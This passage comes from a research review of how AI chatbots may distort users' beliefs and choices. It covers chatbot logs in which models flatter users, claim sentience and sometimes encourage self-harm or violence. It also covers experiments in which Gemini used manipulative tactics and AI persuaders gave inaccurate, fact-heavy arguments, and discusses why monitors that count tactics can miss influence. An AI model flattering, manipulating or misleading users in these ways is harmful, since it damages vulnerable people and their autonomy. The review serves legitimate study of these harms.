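The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. They call the assumed volume conservative because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. The assumption that Claude's rate applies to another service is more doubtful. Claude's users do a lot of programming, which rarely involves this kind of harm, so a service with more personal conversations could have a higher rate even if its model behaved identically. A different model could also behave better or worse. The estimate reasonably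 illustrates how a small rate can affect many conversations, but it is not a measurement of ChatGPT.

### Approval ratings as a misleading signal

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted on the advice against their own values, but it stayed above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief.

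Anthropic presents this as a contrast between how people feel in the moment and how they feel after acting. Part of the contrast comes from the method, because regret is one of the signs the judge uses to identify actualised action distortion. A user who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would probably not be counted. The paper also reports below-average approval for actualised value judgement distortion, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had found no genuine example to test that classifier on.

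The result for false beliefs is more informative because approval stayed high when users hadn't noticed the harm. The ratings alone can't prove that users prefer harmful answers, since people who seek agreement may also rate more generously. But Cheng and colleagues found the same preference when they assigned people to models at random. Together, these results are strong evidence against using approval to measure whether an assistant's advice is good for people.

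It is less clear that training on preferences makes the problem worse. *Who's in Charge?* tested this with 360 artificial prompts chosen because they tended to produce disempowering answers. The researchers generated 32 answers to each prompt and had a preference model pick the best from increasingly large samples. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of its picks should have risen with sample size, but it barely changed in either direction. The model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore did little to reward or penalise this behaviour. The prompts were unrepresentative, and the grader sometimes treated near-identical answers differently, but the result still suggests that a carefully trained preference model is a safer guide than raw user ratings.

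The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving feedback.

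Better models could have contributed to the rise by giving users less to complain about. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with disempowerment potential and 500 complaints about basic mistakes. If the complaints fall to 200 and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%. The researchers found that the rate also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation, but complaints could have declined within each topic too.

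### When deference is reasonable

People often choose to let someone else decide, and can have good reasons. Patients follow doctors' advice, and someone who struggles to write condolence letters may gratefully send a draft unchanged. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deference is not in itself disempowerment and suggests that the approval ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Anthropic adds that users asked for scripts and verdicts and usually accepted them, so they were not passive victims of manipulation.

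Some of what the study flagged supports this objection. In one group, rated as having moderate potential for action distortion, users asked for complete news articles, mostly on military and political topics, that would evade AI detectors. Those articles may harm readers, but it is hard to see what personal judgement the users gave up. Another group, rated severe for authority projection, included code comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

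The scale for value judgements creates a harder problem. An assistant earns a rating of "none" by offering several perspectives and not imposing a judgement. If someone describes being beaten by their partner, a good assistant should be willing to call it abuse, even though it would get a worse rating for this if the scale were applied literally. The researchers recognise part of this problem and note that immediate safety should take precedence over empowerment in a crisis.

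The objection is much weaker for reality distortion, because people who ask for advice don't normally consent to being misinformed. Any team that repeats the study should therefore publish the three rates separately and describe the action rate as a measure of heavy delegation. To find out how much of that delegation is harmful, the team could ask users a few weeks later whether they still stand by what they did.

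### Logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues studied donated logs of 4,761 conversations from 19 participants, many of whom they found through a support group. One participant had died by suicide, and others had suffered serious damage to their relationships or careers. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. In 37.5%, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, for instance by treating a remark as the basis of a multibillion-dollar invention.

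The paper's overall figure for sycophancy is less useful. The paper puts it at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another, and the category includes summarising what the user has just written, which is often harmless and occurred in 36.3% of messages. The paper also doesn't compare these users with people who came to no harm, so we can't tell from the logs whether these rates are unusual.

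After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. These results are consistent with the user and chatbot encouraging each other, but they don't prove it, because some conversations may have been romantic from the start and would have run long anyway.

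Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. When users sent messages about violence towards others, of which there were 82, the chatbots discouraged it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the rate at which they encouraged violence as both 33.3% and 17%. The lower number may be an error, since it matches the rate at which they discouraged violence.

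OpenAI has estimated how common mental health problems such as suicidal intentions are among its users. Its estimate is per user, so it can't be compared directly with the finding that about one Claude conversation in 300 involves severe vulnerability. Both figures describe users' condition, and neither measures whether the chatbot helped or harmed them. Moore and colleagues also point out that automated tools can miss euphemisms for suicide, and recommend caution about any proportion that relies on an LLM's labels.

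### Replaying the conversations with newer models

*DelusionEval* uses the same collection of logs to test whether other models would respond better. It contains 589 conversation excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from 18 users. At each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A judge scores the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The test then returns to the original transcript, so every model responds to the same messages.

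| Replies showing the behaviour | Sycophantic | Delusional | Relational | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 62.2% | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 35.5% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 21% | 15.6% | 11.1% | Below 1% |

"Delusional" replies include those that endorse a delusion or claim sentience, and "relational" ones include declarations of love.

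GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the original replies, yet it looks much better when replayed. This is probably mainly because the researchers chose these stretches for their bad replies, so a second attempt by the same model would usually be better. The original chatbots may also have had memories or hidden instructions that the replay lacks. The replayed GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for measuring progress than the original transcripts, and GPT-5.4 still improves on it by a large margin.

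A model can have low sycophancy and still respond poorly to a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had the lowest sycophancy score (9.9%) but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. An overall score that rewarded low sycophancy would have made Qwen3.5-9B look safe.

Longer conversations made several harmful behaviours more common. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies were delusional. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy. Tests limited to 20 messages probably underestimate some of these risks.

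The replay can't measure the feedback loop. Each new reply is discarded, so the user's next message still responds to what the original chatbot wrote. If a model had challenged a delusion early on, the user might never have sent the later messages, while a model that encouraged the delusion might have made it worse.

*DelusionEval* cites 77.9% agreement between the judge and human labels, but Moore and colleagues measured this with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The replay test uses GPT-5.1 with the same score thresholds, although the two models may use the scale differently. GPT-5.1 may also favour other GPT models, which did particularly well. Having people label a few hundred of the new replies, without knowing which model wrote them, would show how far the rankings depend on the judge.

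## Testing whether people's beliefs and choices change

A chat log can show that someone changed their mind during a conversation, but not that the assistant caused the change. Suppose a resident asks about a bus lane plan, reads three answers and writes "You've convinced me, I'm going to object." The resident may have been leaning that way already, or may have asked only because a neighbour had just complained. To measure the assistant's influence, a researcher needs to know what the resident would have thought without the assistant, which isn't in the log.

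A randomised experiment is a good substitute for observing the same person both with and without a conversation, which is impossible. If chance alone decides who has the conversation, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure. Apart from chance variation, any later difference between them comes from the conversation.

### Running the experiment

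An experiment on the bus lane could have five steps.

1. Two thousand people rate their support for the plan from 0 to 100. Questions on other topics hide the purpose of the study.
2. A program randomly assigns half of them to discuss the plan with the assistant and half to a control condition, here a chat about gardening.
3. Everyone has their conversation.
4. Everyone rates the plan again and gets a chance to act on their opinion, for example by giving up part of their payment to support a campaign.
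5. A month later, the researchers ask for the rating again.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, the assistant group ends at 54, and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 2 points, not 4, because the control group moved by 2 points without discussing the plan.

The baseline rating also makes the estimate more precise. Researchers usually fit an equation such as

$$\text{after}_i = a + \tau T_i + b\,\text{before}_i + \text{error}_i$$

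where *T* is 1 for people who discussed the plan and 0 for the others, and τ is the effect. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing only the final ratings gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.2, so chance could explain the result. If people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, including the first rating narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 3.3.

An average change of 2 points could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, which would hardly matter, or that one person in twenty moved by 40 points and the rest didn't move. To tell these apart, the researchers can compare the share of people in each group who made a large change. If 6% of the control group and 11% of the assistant group rise by at least 20 points, the assistant probably accounts for the extra 5 percentage points, since about 6% would be expected to rise that far without it.

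Large changes can also cancel out. A sycophantic assistant might make supporters of the bus lane more supportive and opponents more opposed, which would leave the average effect close to zero. The researchers should therefore report the effect separately for initial supporters and opponents.

The choice of control determines what the effect means.

| What the control group gets | What the difference measures |
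|---|---|
| No conversation | Everything about taking part in the chat, including the attention |
| A chat about another subject | Discussing this subject with the assistant |
| The same arguments as plain text | What the conversation adds to the arguments |
| A search engine | The assistant compared with a likely alternative |
| A neutral version of the assistant | The slant or flattery alone |

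Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared the effect of talking with a model to the effect of reading a 200-word persuasive message it wrote. Conversation moved opinions 41% further than the message with GPT-4o and 52% further with GPT-4.5. An experiment that only gives people text to read can therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be in conversation.

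Randomisation makes the groups comparable only if similar people finish in both. If opponents of the bus lane get annoyed with the assistant and leave, those who remain will look as though the assistant persuaded them. The team should report dropouts by group. It can also check whether the effect remains after removing the people whose answers most favour the finding from the group with fewer dropouts.

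### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) focuses on manipulation because persuasion is not always harmful. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It separately measures propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result.

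The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). The model was Gemini 3 Pro. The team randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- **Tactics:** the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
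- **Goal only:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention the tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Cards:** participants turned over information cards and didn't talk to a model.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading slanted material. The effect could be larger compared with no information at all.

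In the policy experiments, people discussed a national issue, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with a higher risk of side effects. They could then ask for a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were made up, and the team told participants so afterwards.

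Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured, and as strengthened if it began neutral or on that side and moved further in that direction.

| Domain | Strengthened belief | Flipped belief | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI conditions above cards | Both above cards | Both above cards | No significant difference |
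| Finance | Tactics above goal only, both above cards | Both above cards | No significant difference | Both above cards |
| Health | Goal only below cards | Tactics above goal only and cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the goal-only version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which claimed to show focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training. A model that passes a manipulation test in one domain may therefore fail in another.

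Results differed between countries in every domain, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the health and policy experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These tests combined the conditions, so some of the difference may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of what they had just read.

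### Why counting tactics is not enough

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had an LLM judge look for eight tactics in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses in the tactics condition and 8.8% in the goal-only condition, so the model sometimes used them without being told to.

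A monitor that counts tactics would rate the goal-only version as 71% better. Yet on public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, so the versions may not have been equally effective. The team also counted tactics in only one domain, so nobody knows whether tactics explain the larger effects in finance and health. Still, a fall in tactics can't be assumed to mean an equal fall in influence.

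Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or made participants doubt their surroundings. None of the manipulative tactics had a significant association with behaviour. A monitor that adds up all the tactics could therefore report more manipulation while people's beliefs change less. But these associations don't show what effect each tactic had, because the model chose when to use it. It may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective.

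Counting manipulative tactics is still worthwhile, because manipulation disrespects the person even when it fails, and a provider can count the tactics in its logs without running an experiment. The provider should publish the result as a measure of propensity, meaning how often the assistant tries to manipulate people. Estimating how much the assistant influences people requires regular experiments with people in each domain where it gives important advice.

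### Persuasion by volume

A count of manipulative tactics would also miss the most effective method of persuasion researchers have found. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies. The most effective strategy was to give many facts and pieces of evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved opinions less than that basic instruction did. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average.

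Making models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 62% under the fact-heavy strategy and 78% under the others. When a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 drafts, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive and their accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions has an effect of 15.9 points and produces 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition.

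The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but the result agrees with Allen and colleagues' finding that falsehoods had no advantage over selected facts. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to supply many facts gets more of them wrong.

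Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI models. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, had members of the public discuss British policies by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. It didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

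| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions, out of 100 | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not significantly improve their results. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

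The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limit reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the limit changed speed, length and content together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

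Readers were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The most persuasive style in these experiments also resembles that of ordinary assistants, which tend to give long, quick, fact-filled answers. A provider that wants to monitor influence could track the number of checkable claims per conversation and the share that are false, alongside any count of manipulative tactics.

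The AI also changed what people did with small amounts of money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7p.

### Slanted suggestions and friendly wording

People can absorb an opinion without discussing it with anyone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side expressed that side's opinion more, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

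Some of the same researchers followed this with the experiments on slanted autocomplete suggestions mentioned earlier, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, and another saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. They also moved opinions more than the list did, so writing with the suggestions had an effect beyond that of reading the arguments.

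About 30% of the group accepted no suggestions, and their opinions also shifted. This suggests that seeing the text is enough to shift opinions, but it is weaker evidence than the main result, because people chose whether to accept suggestions and those who accepted none may differ from the rest.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing, so they were less likely to remember their earlier answers and repeat them. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the AI's suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Opinions moved towards the AI's position, but not in the control group.

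Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no measurable difference. A general notice that an assistant may be biased is therefore unlikely to be an adequate safeguard, since readers can't easily correct for a slant without knowing which sentences contain it.

Friendly wording can make false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. Each asked it one question and received a wrong answer, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

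The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which matches the failed warnings in the writing experiments. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, part of this difference may arise because sceptical people are more likely to check. A fairer estimate compares everyone offered the button with everyone who wasn't. The experiment measured how credible people found one answer, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on it.

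### Would the effects occur in ordinary use?

Participants in these experiments were paid, and many people would never spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a machine. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were free to stop after two exchanges and still earn their fee, but they completed seven on average. They had already chosen to take a survey, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would hold such long political conversations elsewhere. If only one person in twenty did, an effect of 13 points among those people would average about 0.65 points across the population.

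This is a strong reason to doubt that a campaign could use a chatbot to change a whole country's opinions. It is much less reassuring about the harms in earlier sections, because the person with the parking fine and the person in a quarrel with their manager start the conversation themselves and want to read the answer. Autocomplete suggestions also reach people who only meant to write something.

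A bigger problem is that the researchers set up nearly all of these models to persuade or to favour one side. Even the goal-only version in Google DeepMind's study had a hidden goal, so its 8.8% does not estimate how often Gemini manipulates people who ask ordinary questions. There is less evidence on uninstructed models, and their effects look smaller. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o's default summaries moved opinions about a fifth as far as the slanted suggestions did. Results from instructed models are best read as showing what an assistant could do if someone misused it or if training gave it a slant.

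To test ordinary use, researchers would randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of an assistant, neither instructed to persuade, and survey them about subjects they had raised themselves. Such a test has to be large to detect small effects. In the bus lane example, a study needs about 900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect, and about 14,000 per group for the same chance of detecting a half-point effect.

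Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated their opinions again. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and chance could explain the remaining effect. A new chance to donate, about four and a half months after the charity experiment, showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders. The team had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, so its results deserve slightly less confidence than the original ones.

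For opinions on public policy, this fading is substantial, and most people would end up close to where they began. How long a changed belief lasts matters less when someone acts on it soon after the conversation, because they can't undo a missed deadline, an angry message or a vote once the belief fades.

No opposing persuader took part in these conversations, so the immediate effects are probably larger than they would be in a public argument, where people also hear from the other side. The follow-up partly accounts for this, because participants spent the intervening months among ordinary news, friends and campaigns, and a small effect remained. Political parties answer each other's messages, but no campaign addresses private beliefs, such as a user's suspicion that their manager left them off an email on purpose rather than by mistake.

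AI influence may also replace something worse. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The experiments didn't measure what people would otherwise have read.

### Repeated exposure

Most concern about low-visibility harms is based on the idea that small influences add up, but there is very little direct evidence on this. In the study of expert persuaders, many participants had several conversations, but each conversation within an experiment was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. The experiments on writing suggestions measured only short-term effects.

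A simple model shows why fading doesn't settle the question. Suppose each conversation moves an opinion by *e* points, and a share *r* of the total shift remains when the next conversation takes place. After many conversations, the shift immediately after each one approaches

$$S = \frac{e}{1-r}$$

If each monthly conversation moves an opinion by 10 points and 40% of the total shift remains a month later, the shift eventually levels off at about 17 points right after each conversation and about 7 points right before the next. Repetition would then sustain an effect that would otherwise nearly disappear. This holds only if the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first. People might stop listening, or come to trust the assistant more, and nobody has measured which happens.

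The best-known long trial measured wellbeing rather than beliefs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

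On average, people ended the four weeks slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Random assignment does allow comparisons between the conditions, which differed only slightly. For example, people assigned personal topics ended about 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4 than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

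People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's most worrying result, but the researchers did not assign how long each person used the chatbot, so growing loneliness could have caused the heavier use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which does not account for loneliness that grew during the trial.

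Usage time also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Voice users seemed less lonely and less dependent once Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, but the voices had led people to talk longer, about six minutes a day instead of four. Because the assignment changed usage time, adjusting for it can undo the benefit of randomization: people who talk for six minutes by text may differ from people who talk that long by voice.

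A better test of accumulation would randomly assign the amount of use as well as the type. One group could discuss a subject with the assistant once, another every week for three months, and a third not at all. All three would answer the same questions about their beliefs at the start, at the end and several months later. If the weekly group's beliefs changed no more than those of the group with one conversation, the case that influence accumulates would be much weaker.

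## Following AI-written content that users pass on

The experiments so far measured the person who had the conversation. When that person sends or posts what the assistant wrote, as the parent did with the letter about the school merger, the text also reaches people who weren't part of the conversation. Each step from the draft to its readers leaves different evidence, and no single person or organization has all of it.

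| Step | What someone can observe | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes a draft | The provider has the prompt and the draft | Whether the user ever used it |
| The user adopts it | The provider has any edits made in the chat | Edits made elsewhere, and how much the user kept |
| The user posts or sends it | Anyone can read a public text | Private messages, and the prompt behind the text |
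| Other people read it | The platform has counts of views and replies | Whether readers believed it or knew where it came from |
| A chatbot cites it | Anyone can follow the link | Whether the claim began with a model |

The largest gap in tracking is between the model's draft and the text a user publishes. A provider could search the web for long phrases from these drafts, but this would find only public texts that users had barely edited. Most researchers therefore start with the published text and estimate how much of it came from a model.

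### Estimating the AI share of a large body of text

The obvious method is to run a detector on every document and count the flags, but errors on single documents can distort the total. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimate the total directly. Let *P* be the distribution of human texts, *Q* the distribution of AI texts and α the AI share. The whole collection then follows the mixture

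$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

A single word is enough to show how this works. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human texts, 10% of AI texts and 2.8% of the letters a newspaper received this year. Then

$$2.8\% = (1-\alpha)\times 1\% + \alpha \times 10\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = \frac{2.8-1}{10-1} = 20\%$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, treating the word as a detector with 10% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The word is unreliable for judging a single letter, because 90% of AI letters don't contain it and humans wrote 29% of the letters that do. It can still give a fair estimate of the AI-written share of the whole collection. With 10,000 letters, the 95% interval is about 16% to 24%.

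Liang and colleagues combine many words to narrow the interval. They developed the method on peer reviews of research papers.

1. They collect reviews from before ChatGPT, which people must have written.
2. They give a language model the same papers and instructions, and it writes a matching set of AI reviews.
3. They count how often each adjective appears in the sentences of each set, which gives estimates of *P* and *Q*.
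4. They find the α that makes the sentences *x* in the new reviews most likely, by maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_i \log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

The method was also tested on mixtures of human and AI text with a known AI share. For reviews at four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release, the estimated AI share ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of sentences. It found no significant AI use in reviews for the *Nature* group of journals.

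### How much public writing is AI-assisted

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to four kinds of public writing.

| Text | Date | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the American consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | 17.7% |
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% |
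| Company press releases on PRNewswire | September 2024 | 16.5% |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | October 2023 | 5–10% |
| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% |

Liang and colleagues suggest reading these figures as a lower bound, because the method misses AI text that people edited heavily. But in their own tests, the method overestimated the AI share. It reported 1.8% for complaints written entirely by people and 17.1% for a mixture with 15% AI text. These tests suggest that the complaints figure should be closer to 16% and the United Nations figure closer to 11%, before any allowance for edited text. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows how much edited AI text the method misses.

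Growth levelled off in all four kinds of writing from late 2023. Either most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or newer models had become harder to detect.

Data from 2026 show no levelling off in AI-written content on the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected two detectors' results for false positives and missed cases. It estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

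The 24% is a share of pages, so a page with one AI paragraph counts in full, while the estimates for complaints and press releases are shares of sentences. The 24% also covers both old and new pages. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by the company Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles stayed roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. A flat share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages, because the new articles join older ones that people wrote. But it would not by itself make that rise accelerate, so pages in other languages or of other kinds may explain the acceleration.

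*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the detector Pangram to check 186,507 online newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At three national papers, it was 4.6% for opinion pieces and 0.7% for other articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from guest writers such as politicians and executives. Of 200 flagged articles the team read, only seven disclosed AI use. The team included staff of the company that makes Pangram, but an independent study also found that the detector had a low false positive rate, at 0.08%.

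Even a detector that labels text perfectly can be misleading about a story's origin. Pangram labelled one article as human-written but flagged a quotation in it as AI text, probably because the person quoted had used AI to draft a statement for the reporter, who may not have known.

### Why the estimates drift

All these methods assume that AI text and human text keep the characteristics they had in the reference samples, but models change. Suppose a new model uses "meticulous" in 5% of its texts instead of 10%. A true AI share of 20% would then produce the word in 1.8% of letters, and the old formula would give an estimate of 9%. The same error would occur if users deleted the word from half of their drafts. Liang and colleagues checked their press release figures by building the AI reference sample with a newer model, and the estimates rose slightly.

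People also pick up vocabulary from models, which pushes the estimate the other way. If human writers start using "meticulous" in 2% of their texts, the formula gives an AI share of 11% for a collection with no AI text. There is good evidence that this is happening. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", rose abruptly after its release. Some of those speakers could have been reading from AI-written scripts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reduces this problem by using only conversational podcasts, and finds the same trend in about 11 million words from before 2022 and 11 million from after. The podcasts were about science and technology, chosen because their speakers are likely to encounter AI text, so the general public's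 vocabulary has probably changed less.

The human reference sample can also be wrong from the start, because writers in different countries and fields prefer different words. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by estimating the AI share of academic papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, once with a single human baseline and once with a separate baseline for each country and field. Any AI share it finds in those papers is an error. A newspaper could run the same test on its letters from before ChatGPT, and report the AI share only for groups of writers whose earlier letters score close to zero.

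### Separating AI-written text from harmful text

A high AI share does not measure harm. A complaint to a bank may be clearer because a model helped write it, and Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas where fewer people have degrees. To measure harm, someone has to read the texts, but the mixture method doesn't label individual documents, so it can't be used to choose which ones to read.

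Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 100 it had labelled as human-written. They found at least one made-up or wrong claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. AI may not be the whole cause of this gap, because AI articles are more common at small newspapers, which may have fewer editors to catch any kind of mistake.

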